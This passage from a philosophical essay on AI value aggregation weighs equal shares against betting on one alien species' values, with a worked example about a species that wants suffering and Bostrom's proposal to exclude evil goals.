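Averaging loses less if one arrangement can satisfy several species at once. Bostrom gives the example of people who want the world to contain duck-like things but don't know whether that means things that walk like ducks or things that quack like them. An AI that values both might find something that does both. But overlap also makes betting on one species less dangerous, because an AI that chose the wrong one would still create some of what the right one wants.

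The comparison changes again if some species want terrible things. Suppose one of the 1,000 wants to fill space with suffering. Equal shares give it 10^8 galaxies for certain. If the 40 percent chance of error is spread evenly over the other species, the bet gives it about a 0.04 percent chance of getting everything, or an expected 4 × 10^7 galaxies. The bet leads to less suffering on average, but suffering could fill the whole universe. Bostrom would exclude plausibly evil goals and argues that if the rest are at worst neutral, we risk only diluting the good. To apply that rule to species it has never met, the AI would have to recognise what humans consider evil without having found any humans to learn it from.
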